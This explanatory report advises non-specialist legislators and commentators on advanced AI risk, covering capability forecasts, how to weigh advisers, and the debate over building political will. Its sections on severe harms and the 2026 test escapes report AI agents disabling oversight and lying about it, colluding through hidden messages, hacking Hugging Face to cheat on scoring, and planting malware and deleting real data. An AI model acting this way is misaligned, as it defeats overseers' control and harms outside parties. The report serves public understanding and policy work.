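# How a non-specialist policymaker can help reduce the risks of advanced AI

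## Why most advice on AI risk does not fit politicians and commentators

Advanced AI risk is the chance that the most capable AI systems will cause very large harm, through loss of control, misuse or the concentration of power. Governments have discussed it at international summits since November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park. The decisions fall largely to people who have never trained a model or studied AI governance: ministers, legislators, and the columnists and public intellectuals whose arguments reach them. In this report, a non-specialist policymaker is anyone without training in the field who has public influence over AI policy, whether through holding office or having an audience. Much of the published advice on how to help is written for other readers, usually people early in their careers who can spend years becoming experts.

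### How the systems work

Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but they make an AI model by adjusting the strengths of the connections in a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, until it does well on examples. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that over 100 experts helped to produce, describes two main rounds of training. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. A language model is typically trained to predict the next word, a process that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer or correct answers to mathematical problems.

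An AI agent is a model that developers have connected to tools, such as a web browser, a memory and the controls of a computer, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. For example, an agent can book a flight rather than just list the options, as a chatbot would. According to Bengio and colleagues, agents at the end of 2025 could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. They now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

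Developers can do all this largely without understanding how the finished model reaches its answers. What a model has learned is spread across billions or trillions of numbers, and researchers often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output. Techniques for looking inside a model depend on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead.

An AI system's behavior is also hard to predict because its training objective captures only part of what the developer wants. A model can predict the next word well without being truthful or helpful. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues recount, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Training had not distinguished getting the coin from going to that spot, so nobody could tell which the agent had learned until the coin moved.

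Tests before release catch some errors, but leading models now regularly recognize test prompts, and in some experiments they have behaved differently when they did. No one can yet show that a large AI model meets a numerical standard of reliability, as engineers often can for aircraft and bridges, so a developer may declare a model safe in good faith and be wrong.

### Routes to severe harm

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Bengio and colleagues argue that this would require a system able to evade oversight and carry out long plans, a tendency to use those abilities against its operators' wishes, and an opportunity to do so, such as access to cloud computing or a power grid. Researchers have seen parts of this in the laboratory, where models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have disabled a simulated oversight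 mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. The review concluded that the systems of 2025 could not cause a real loss of control, partly because agents failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. That reason has weakened as agents have improved.

A model with no defects can still be misused if a user has bad intentions and the safeguards fail. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

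AI could concentrate power even if the systems work exactly as their owners intend. A company or government with sole use of the most capable AI could gain advantages that courts, voters and rivals cannot offset. Bengio and colleagues do not devote a chapter to this danger, but some of their findings are relevant to it. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps the number of frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time) small. Those companies also have more capable systems for internal use than the ones they offer the public.

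Experts disagree widely about how large the risk is. Some think losing control of AI could plausibly lead to human extinction. Others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behavior in time. They disagree mainly about what future systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave and where people will deploy them, and evidence about present systems cannot settle these questions. Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because a rule adopted early may prove useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may mean acting too late.

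### Advice for future specialists

The best-known guides to working on this problem come from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do a lot of good. *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised in 2023) argued that there might be room for hundreds of people to build expertise in the field, and recommended the path above all to Americans who could get into a top graduate school in law, policy, international relations or machine learning. Its November 2025 successor, *The US AI policy landscape*, recommends first building "career capital", meaning knowledge, contacts, credentials and a reputation, and then moving to a post with direct influence over AI. For example, a young person might take an internship in Congress and spend much of it answering phones, because the contacts and the feel for how Congress works will be useful later.

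80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* advises readers to learn how AI systems work and what the current proposals are, earn a policy master's degree or a law degree if they can, write online, apply for fellowships, and meet people. It is not unusual for someone entering a new policy field in Washington to have twenty or thirty informational coffees. Some jobs require a security clearance, which can take many months. The guide acknowledges that "the path to influence is long".

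This advice is sensible for its intended readers. It describes politicians as the people those readers will one day brief. 80,000 Hours calls elected officials "necessarily generalists" who rely on specialists even for their priorities and overall goals. The newer government guide adds that they don't have time to become expert in every issue, so they depend on people they trust. All of this is written from the adviser's perspective and offers little help to a minister who wants to know which adviser to trust.

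Most of these steps, including the degree, the fellowship and the thirty coffees, help an unknown person win the confidence of people with power. A sitting senator already has power, and people seek meetings with her. She cannot leave for two years of graduate school, or set aside taxes, hospitals and her constituents to specialize in AI. A columnist is in much the same position, since a general audience may not keep reading a column that covers only AI.

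The timing differs as well. Career capital grows over years, so a beginner loses little by starting slowly, but a politician's influence may end at the next election. *The US AI policy landscape* acknowledges a version of this problem. It suggests that people should turn to AI sooner if they expect the most important decisions within three to five years, which is roughly one term of office.

Advice about party allegiance also fits elected politicians poorly. 80,000 Hours warns newcomers that past ties to a party, even donations, can shut them out of jobs when the other side governs. An elected politician is already tied to a party, and any measure she champions may become associated with it. The same guide lists tying AI safety to one political camp among the ways to do harm by accident.

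Some of the advice does carry over. The guides stress "policy windows", short periods in which a crisis makes new law possible. Congress, for example, passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Specialists prepare for these periods so that officials will call them, but a legislator will be voting whether or not she has prepared, and six weeks is very little time to form a first opinion. The warning about mistakes applies more strongly to her than to a junior analyst, because a harmful law is much harder to reverse than a misguided think tank report.

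### What legislators know, and who helps them

Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez, a policy advisor at ControlAI, a group that campaigns for regulation of the most advanced AI systems, briefed over 70 British parliamentarians. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, a similar share in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she reports that 80 to 85 percent of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most of these had done little more than occasionally use a chatbot, for example to help with a speech. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

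The percentages are one campaigner's estimate, not a test result. They may also make Parliament look better informed than it is. García Martínez first sought out members interested in AI risk, and everyone in the group had agreed to a meeting about it, so the colleagues who never replied could well have known less.

Her figures on staff explain much of the rest. A member of the House of Commons typically has three to five employees, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures usually have two to four, and some members of the House of Lords have none. Most staff members wanted to learn more but often said they lacked the time. Congress has one advantage, which is that its committees employ specialists in their subjects. An ordinary member's personal staff still divide their time among constituents, scheduling, press and many policy areas.

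In an office like this, a mistaken assumption can go uncorrected for a long time. After hearing about the risks, one parliamentarian told García Martínez that if a company were developing an unacceptably dangerous system, its board would stop it: "That is what boards are for!" Bengio and colleagues give a standard economic reason to doubt this. Much of the harm from an AI system may fall on outsiders, so the company that builds it has less reason to prevent the harm than society does, and a firm that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to a less careful rival. This takes only a minute to explain, but several of the parliamentarians said that the people who usually came to talk to them about AI were lobbyists for technology firms, who talked about its benefits.

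### Influence without proposals

In his August 2022 column *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, the prominent American commentator Matthew Yglesias wrote that he took the danger from AI seriously and had said so several times. But he was writing five columns a week and thought that repeating the warning would only bore people. He had told people closer to the work that he would like to write about AI policy if they had ideas for him, "but they mostly don't". He concluded that he was doing nearly everything he could about the problem and yet barely doing anything.

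A comparison in the same column supports the complaint. Yglesias had written more about preventing pandemics than about AI, which he attributed to having specific pandemic measures to argue for rather than to any particular disagreement about the odds. He had the same readers and much the same concern for both topics. He could perhaps have looked for AI proposals himself, but a generalist who finds one still has to judge whether it is any good.

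Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist who had covered policy in Washington for many years, described the shortage from the legislators' side in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours. He argued that legislation tends to come in bursts after something goes wrong, and that legislators then use whatever ideas are available. Those ideas need to be "on the shelf", meaning worked out in detail and tested by critics, and they must come from someone legislators already know and trust. He thought the field needed many more such ideas.

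Klein also found that people who feared for humanity's survival often could not say what Congress was considering. When he asked his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, whose package of proposals was best, Wiblin replied that he did not follow American policy closely enough to know. Friends of Klein's who worried about AI had not read the main speech on the subject by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. Policymakers relied on the heads of the AI companies to what Klein called a weird degree. Klein had no worked-out policy himself on the question that interested him most, how AI companies should make their money. When asked for one, he named a few things he would ban or fund but admitted that he had no plausible objective ready.

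These complaints date from 2022 and 2023, and bills with full text now exist. Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, wrote that he had spent months reading and talking about AI without writing about it, and was tiring of a debate that sorted everyone into "doomers" and optimists. In February 2026 he published a column about writer's block. He had an idea for an article on how feminism changed the teaching workforce, but could not tell whether such articles were still worth writing if AI was about to change everything. DeLong (2026), in *Reacting to Matt Yglesias's Confession*, likened him to Buridan's ass, which starves between two equal piles of hay. Yglesias had wanted measures to argue for in 2022, but by 2026 he was unsure how much of the predicted change to believe.

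## Learning enough to judge the claims, and choosing whom to trust

A legislator needs working answers to a few questions about AI before she votes, though she doesn't have to settle how far it will change the world. Different answers favor different laws. If capabilities grow slowly, a legislature can wait for harm before responding, as it does with most products. If developers cannot control their own models, a rule that applies only when a product goes on sale comes too late. If safeguards against misuse often fail, money may be better spent protecting hospitals and power grids than supervising AI companies. And if AI systems already do much of the work of improving AI, a law that takes three years to pass may govern models that nobody uses any more. Experts disagree about all of this, so she also needs to know which of their disputes matter for her vote.

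### How fast capabilities are growing, and what experts expect

The International AI Safety Report is a good first thing to read. Its second and latest full edition came out in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of the panel that advised on it. Bengio and colleagues recommend no policies and cover only risks from the most capable systems, leaving out bias, privacy and copyright, which the first edition included. Their senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who sees AI as a normal technology that will spread gradually. Neither had to agree with every sentence, but a newcomer can trust the report more because people with such different views reviewed it.

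According to the review, AI progress up to 2030 could stall for lack of data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate sharply if AI begins to speed up AI research. The review's weakness is its age. It gave half-hour programming tasks as the limit of what agents could do reliably, and that limit was out of date within months.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, provides a more current measure. It estimates the longest software task that a model completes four times out of five, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* puts the best result at 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026. On May 8 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached three hours and six minutes. Experts the institute surveyed in those same weeks had expected about 3.4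 hours by the end of December. They also gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030, a date that already looks too late. But these are software tasks, and a minister can't infer from a high score how well the model would run a benefits office.

The survey, published in June 2026, is the best recent record of what experts expect, provided the reader knows exactly what it asked. The institute asked how likely it is that more than half of its panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and in what year if so. It defined the term as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

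The median expert gave an 80 percent chance. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median year of 2047.

Multiplying the medians gives very roughly a 20 percent chance of human-level AI by 2039 and a 40 percent chance by 2050. A headline such as "experts expect human-level AI in 2050" would leave out both the condition on the forecast and how demanding the definition is. A system could do great damage long before it could replace the best lawyers, accountants and architects all at once, so safety rules may be needed well before 2050.

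The panel's average view also hides a wide spread. Experts put a 35 percent chance on AI mattering about as much as electricity by 2040, and an 11 percent chance on it mattering about as much as the rise of humans. A legislator cannot wait for them to agree, but she can ask whether she would regret a bill if AI progressed as slowly as some forecasters expect, or as quickly as others do.

### The test escapes of 2026

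Accidents provide the best evidence on whether developers can control their models. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents to test how well several of its models could break into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without the internet, but agents stuck on impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared storage system. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to look for clues to how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. Some agents refused to take part and wrote that the activity was unethical.

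Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's own alarm went off three days later, and the company connected the two events on July 20. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team had noticed in late May that agents were using a message board and reaching the internet. The people who handled an outage in early July did not understand what this activity meant. They accidentally cleared the board while repairing the system, and the tests resumed.

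The model behind most of the attack was internal and never intended for release. A law that applies only once a company offers a model to the public would not have covered it. OpenAI had also left off safeguards that it uses for customers. It estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though this is the company's own judgment, made in hindsight, about a system it has since improved. If the estimate is right, part of the remedy is easy to apply, and a legislator can reasonably ask why OpenAI had not already done so.

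Anthropic then searched its own records and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. Its fuller assessment in September added a fourth case. All four happened in security exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

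In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and copied and deleted data. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. When researchers reran it from earlier points in the exercise, it usually did not stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

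In July Anthropic described the cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models tended to dismiss or misread good evidence that they weren't, and that they had acted recklessly. It also admitted that its tests before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe. In a simulated version of the worst case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time, which is an improvement but still not reassuring.

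There is evidence on the other side too. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as serious. Its models never tried to hide what they had done, and it found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. OpenAI's agents were also trying to pass a test, and staff could shut them down once they noticed. Both companies had switched off protections for the exercises, so the incidents are weak evidence of how models behave for ordinary customers and stronger evidence of what a capable model might do when used by someone who has removed its safeguards. These two companies are not unusual, since The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

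Politicians had to respond long before the detailed accounts came out on August 26. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes two bills that members of the House of Representatives had proposed by July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its role. A legislator who began reading in July would have had to choose between those bills without knowing that the main model was internal or that OpenAI had missed signs in May.

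### Misuse and automated research

Evidence on safeguards against misuse is weaker, because it comes mostly from the companies that run them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. This is good evidence that criminals try to use the models and that Anthropic catches some of them, but it can't show how many Anthropic missed. A rise in the number of disrupted operations could mean more crime or better detection. In either case, a legislator would learn nothing about open-weight models (models that anyone can download and change), whose users can remove the safeguards on their own computers.

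Automated research matters because it could create a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI, and the improved systems do so faster. Whether this would lead to an explosion of capabilities is disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round of questions that the institute designed around this feedback loop. Developers hold most of the data, and a company that states what share of its research AI performs has usually chosen the definition too.

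In the outside investigation at OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues had six days and far more material than three people could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. The agents produced over a thousand pages, and the investigators say they could not have done the work in that time without them. They also found that the agents made errors and showed poor judgment, and thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes. This suggests that AI already makes some research much faster but leaves people with results they don't have time to check, though one investigation can't show how common that is inside the companies.

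### Weighing an adviser

A non-specialist cannot check most of these claims herself, so much depends on whom she asks. Four things are worth finding out about any adviser, and an aide can do most of the research in an afternoon.

A policymaker can first check an adviser's interests, including who pays the adviser, who would gain from the recommended rule, and which public statements the adviser would be embarrassed to retract. An interest shouldn't disqualify an adviser, because nearly every adviser has one. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, argues that money and effort should go to advocacy rather than more research. He then points out that his own organization does advocacy and tells readers to "discount accordingly". An adviser who volunteers an interest deserves some credit, but the advice still needs to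 be discounted.

Access to evidence is easier to overlook. A confident professor may never have seen an internal model, and a company's lobbyist may never have read its incident reports. Wijk and colleagues describe their own funding and access in detail. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free computing credits. They saw over a thousand unredacted records of what the agents did, most with small gaps. OpenAI set the dates they could study and could remove non-public information from the text. The two sides agreed on seven questions, none of which was whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. A reader can therefore trust them a good deal on how the agents behaved, but should not cite them on whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

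To judge an adviser's track record, the aide should look for dated predictions, such as what the adviser wrote two years ago about what AI would be able to do by now, because almost anyone can explain an event afterwards. Being wrong once is forgivable, particularly in a field where AI can nearly reach by May the level a panel of experts forecast for December. An adviser who has been wrong in the same direction five times and has never mentioned it deserves less trust.

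The last question for an adviser is what would change their mind. Both someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated and someone who expects catastrophe should be able to name an event that would count against their view. If an adviser treats every incident as proof of the danger and every quiet month as proof that the danger is hidden, they are no longer using evidence. It helps to write the answer down with a date, because people forget what they said.

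### Where an office can get advice

A policymaker can be surest of her own staff's loyalty, but they usually have less time than her other advisers. Fellowships offer more expertise at no cost to the office. TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices for about a year, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with technical backgrounds in Congress, agencies and think tanks.

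The dispute is over who funds the fellows. Politico reported in October 2023 that Horizon's money came largely from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Critics objected that the funder had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the fellows would draw attention away from present harms and toward distant dangers. Horizon replied that it does not tell fellows which policies to support. That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other technology companies were helping to fund a different group of AI fellows in the Senate, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. An office can accept a fellow from any of these programs if it knows who the funder is and gets a second opinion on questions that affect the funder's interests. It should also plan for the fellow's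 departure, since the fellow will take most of the office's knowledge of AI with them.

Legislative research services don't sell a product or campaign for a cause. The Congressional Research Service works only for Congress, answers members' questions in confidence and does not recommend policies. The House of Commons Library does similar work for British MPs. These services are excellent sources on what the law says and what other countries have tried, but they have no special access to information from inside the AI companies.

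The main government testing institutes are the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. Their staff can test models directly, but they answer to ministers, and much of what they learn stays confidential. They also make mistakes, or at least take risks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the British institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access. In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House chose not to publish it. A member of Congress can at least ask to read the framework.

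Academics can usually speak more freely than officials or employees, though some depend on industry grants and most cannot examine unreleased models. Campaign groups know the arguments well and can supply a draft amendment at short notice, but they will have selected the evidence that supports it. Companies have the best information and the most to gain or lose, and some now offer policymakers bills they have written.

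Companies also get the most time with officials. In 2023 senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Google alone had ten. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites these figures from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group published them in *Byte by byte* in November 2023, so they don't cover the whole year. According to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, companies' share of European Parliament members' meetings on AI rose from 56 percent in 2019–22 to 66 percent in 2023.

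A count of meetings does not measure influence. Officials writing rules for an industry have good reason to talk to it, and some of those 84 meetings may have been hostile. But an official who hears from companies seven times for every conversation with civil society will know the industry's objections well and may never have heard the replies. A single office can easily correct this by having an aide keep a list of who has come to talk about AI and invite whoever is missing.

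### How learning goes wrong

Relying on one adviser is the most common mistake, and it can be hard for the policymaker to notice. Suppose a fellow with strong views joins a senator's office, suggests the reading, picks the experts and drafts the questions. After three months the senator has heard the same opinion from eight people and takes it for a consensus. Something similar happens with numbers. The Commission figures have appeared in a press statement, a magazine article and an essay, but all three rely on one count by one campaign group. The count may well be right, but the three publications together are no stronger evidence than the count alone.

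A striking demonstration can lead policymakers to conclude more than it shows. In spring 2026, members of the House Homeland Security Committee watched a briefing on AI models whose safeguards had been bypassed, and saw how such a model could help someone plan a school shooting or a bombing. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* quotes Representative August Pfluger calling it "very scary" and asking for guardrails. His alarm was reasonable, and the demonstration did show that people can defeat the safeguards on some models. It could not show how often they do, how much the answers add to what a search engine already offers, or which law would help, so a member who saw it would still need other evidence to judge an AI safety bill.

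Trying to cover everything in one meeting leaves too little time to examine any one claim. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House subcommittee's roundtable that April, at which members raised chatbots and government data, fake pornography, military targeting, energy use, and how to attract AI firms to their districts. Representative Eli Crane asked whether the country might be engineering its own destruction. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied that he did not think AI would kill us, but that the government should seriously fund safety research. The members were clearly worried and willing to learn, but with a dozen subjects to discuss, nobody could stay with Crane's question long enough to find out why Atkinson was confident, or why he wanted the research anyway.

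### Twenty hours with one aide

A busy legislator can find twenty hours, about two a week for ten weeks, if her aide keeps the time free. The plan below counts only her hours. The aide attends everything, reads the longer documents in full, and keeps a dated record of each important claim and who made it. The legislator can read the executive summary and loss-of-control chapter of Bengio and colleagues in about two hours, and the July accounts by OpenAI and by Wijk and colleagues in another two if she skips the technical parts.

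| Hours | What she does | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tries a current AI agent on the office's own work, such as comparing two bills | Where was it wrong, and would we have noticed? |
| 4 | Reads the scientific review and the two accounts of the July incident | Which of these claims rest on the company's word alone? |
| 1 | Meets the legislative research service | Which existing laws already cover these harms? Who enforces them? |
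| 2 | Visits a government testing institute | What has a company refused to show you? What happened the last time you found a serious problem? |
| 1 | Meets an independent evaluator | Who chose the questions you could study? What could you not publish? |
| 2 | Meets two frontier developers, an hour each | Which models do your staff use that the public cannot, and which safeguards cover them? How much of your research does AI do, and how do you measure it? |
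| 2 | Meets two academics who disagree, together | What is the narrowest factual question that divides you? What does each of you expect to see within a year? |
| 1 | Meets a campaign group | Who funds you? Which part of your case is weakest? |
| 1 | Meets a critic of new rules, ideally a small developer | Which rule would cost you most, and how much? What event would persuade you that you needed one? |
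| 3 | Writes a two-page note on what she believes, while the aide argues the other side | Which single fact, if false, would change this? |
| 1 | Shows the note to whichever critic was most useful | What have I got wrong? |

The order of the meetings matters more than the exact hours. She meets the government testers and the independent evaluator before the companies, so that she already knows what a good answer sounds like. She asks both developers the same questions because one will often answer what the other won't, which makes evasion easier to spot. She meets the two academics together because each would sound persuasive alone, and she would have no way to choose between them.

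Legislators should keep the three hours of writing, though they will be tempted to skip them. A legislator can attend ten good meetings and still be unable to say what she thinks, and she will find this out quickly when she tries to write. The note should give her view on each of the main questions, how sure she is, and what she expects to happen in the next six months. If she has only five hours, she could read the executive summary, visit the testing institute, hear the two academics and write a single page. The aide then schedules a date six months later to compare the note with what happened.

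## Choosing a contribution that fits the office or platform

A policymaker who has read up on advanced AI risk must decide how to use a few hours a week, and people who work on the problem disagree about what is scarcest. Some say it is political will, the willingness of people who make and enforce policy to act on a problem at some sacrifice to themselves. If so, she should spend her hours talking to colleagues. Others say it is workable detail, in which case she should spend them with someone who can draft a law.

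### The case for building political will

In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the head of CeSIA sorts policymakers into four levels of commitment. At level 0, they know that serious people think AI poses a very large danger. At level 1 they agree, at level 2 they push for safety measures, and at level 3 they keep pushing even if they are alone or have to give something up. He estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums have not reached level 0.

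Congress is somewhat further along. By his account, 40 current members, about 7 percent, have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI), up from a handful in early 2023. He rates those discussions at level 0 or 1. He counts only about three members at level 3: Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who introduced a bill to require testing of frontier models before release, and Senator Bernie Sanders.

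*What Washington Says About AGI* uses a different method and gets a different number, roughly 20 members of Congress who take AGI seriously. It used one AI model to look up each member's public statements and another to score them, and it warns that the results are noisy. The names are more useful than the total. Representatives Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie are on the list, but their stated worry is losing an AI race to China. A member can be convinced that AI will become very powerful and conclude that the United States should build it faster, so raising awareness does not always produce support for safety rules.

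The head of CeSIA also argues that good ideas already exist and go unused. He cites 2024 ratings from SaferAI, a group that assesses how companies manage risk. Anthropic received the highest score, 35 percent, but a company that adopted every good practice found in the industry would have scored 59 percent. His other example is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would make it harder to build a dangerous virus. The US government's AI Action Plan mentions this screening, but it is still not compulsory.

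He partly blames his own field, and cites a 2025 estimate that US AI governance has about 203 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. He would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates per researcher. The estimate comes from an advocate who classified people mainly by job title, so a researcher who regularly briefs Congress still counts as a researcher. It also doesn't measure whether an additional researcher or an additional advocate would do more good.

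His largest claim relies on Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who also took part in the outside investigation at OpenAI. Greenblatt compared futures in which the world puts more or less effort into making AI safe. In Plan D, roughly the present situation, perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place. In Plan A, governments enforce a strong international agreement and slow AI development. The head of CeSIA reports that Greenblatt first estimated the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 percent under Plan D and 7 percent under Plan A, a reduction of 84 percent. Greenblatt has since raised the Plan A figure to about 19 percent, which lowers the reduction to 58 percent, and even that applies only if Plan A is nearly ideal.

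Even the smaller reduction would be very valuable. But these are one well-informed person's judgments, and nobody can check them against data. They also reflect more than political will, since governments must both want an agreement and know how to verify it. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project in which Washington and Beijing delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, took up most of its team's time for a year. If one plan takes that much specialist labor, detailed plans are scarce too.

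### The case for working out the details

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Over 32,000 people had signed by the time the blogger Zvi described the reaction in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Dean Ball, who had helped write the AI Action Plan, called the statement counterproductive and silly, and said that any real policy to carry it out "would not feel nice to sign".

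In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, an episode of Liron Shapira's podcast, Ball argued that a ban on superintelligence has to be a law, and the law has to define superintelligence. He said the definition would probably cover systems that most people would want, such as one that has solved the open problems of mathematics and reasons about law better than any lawyer but threatens nobody. He added that researchers would have to build large parts of a dangerous system to find out whether it was safe, so lawmakers would have to exempt some group from the ban, and that group would have a monopoly.

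Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, replied that the law need not define superintelligence. It could require a company to convince independent experts that a powerful system will not cause certain harms, as a drug company must before it sells a medicine. Ball answered that this was a licensing system rather than a ban, and that industries threatened by AI would use a regulator with such broad powers to block useful technology. Whoever is right about licensing, the exchange supports Ball's complaint about vagueness, because within a few minutes of questions the call for a prohibition had become a proposal for a new agency, which some signatories may not want.

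Tegmark also replied, as Zvi recounts, that people were right to demand a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Zvi welcomes the practical, incremental work that Ball prefers, but doubts it will be enough and sees no reason for it to replace bolder demands. Ball's case would be stronger if he could point to a good bill that a slogan had displaced.

Some evidence suggests that raising alarm without a proposal can backfire. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) notes that *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. In the same article, the commentator Anton Leicht worries that a mass movement would push for whatever is popular, such as a halt to data centers, and drop the extreme risks that experts care about most.

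Much of the dispute is about how large the danger is. Ball told 80,000 Hours that his big concern is locking in a bad arrangement and so causing the outcome everyone wanted to avoid. The head of CeSIA replies that if AI takeover is about 50% likely, delay is far more dangerous than a clumsy law. Ball thinks takeover is much less likely than that. A legislator who can't tell which estimate is right should give extra weight to measures she would not regret in either case, which is also how Ball chooses. He opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024 and supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025. *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* attributes the change to the new abilities of reasoning models, so better drafting may not be the reason he supported SB 53.

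### What happened in 2026

Events that spring supported the argument about will. Anthropic's Mythos model had shown how good AI was becoming at breaking into software, and the head of CeSIA raised it in meetings with ministers' offices. Officials became more interested in cyberattacks but not in loss of control, and several asked whether it was all hype. The House members who met that April were also worried, but they had no shared request.

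Events in September fit his argument less well. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relays a Semafor report that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill. People familiar with the talks attributed them mainly to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. None of the three senators was among the champions the head of CeSIA had counted that summer. But Thune leads the Senate majority and Cruz chairs the Senate commerce committee, so they could get a bill to a vote, which Sanders could not.

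One employee's resignation apparently had more effect than a great many briefings. But years of advocacy may have prepared the senators to take Coxon seriously, and nobody can test whether the resignation would have had the same effect without it.

The senators then lacked time to work out the text. Semafor's sources thought the bill might be ready within a week, while OpenAI was lobbying Congress publicly and privately. The two House bills in July had come even faster. At that speed, legislators use whatever text is already available, and companies can afford to have some ready.

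Governments therefore mainly lack the will to act in quiet months, and detailed plans in the weeks after a shock. Whittlestone, of the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, gives advice that fits this pattern in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*. She was responding to the change of mood between the Bletchley summit and the Paris summit in early 2025, where US Vice President JD Vance said he was not there to talk about AI safety. She suggests making better arguments to officials and the public, and preparing rules now for when interest returns.

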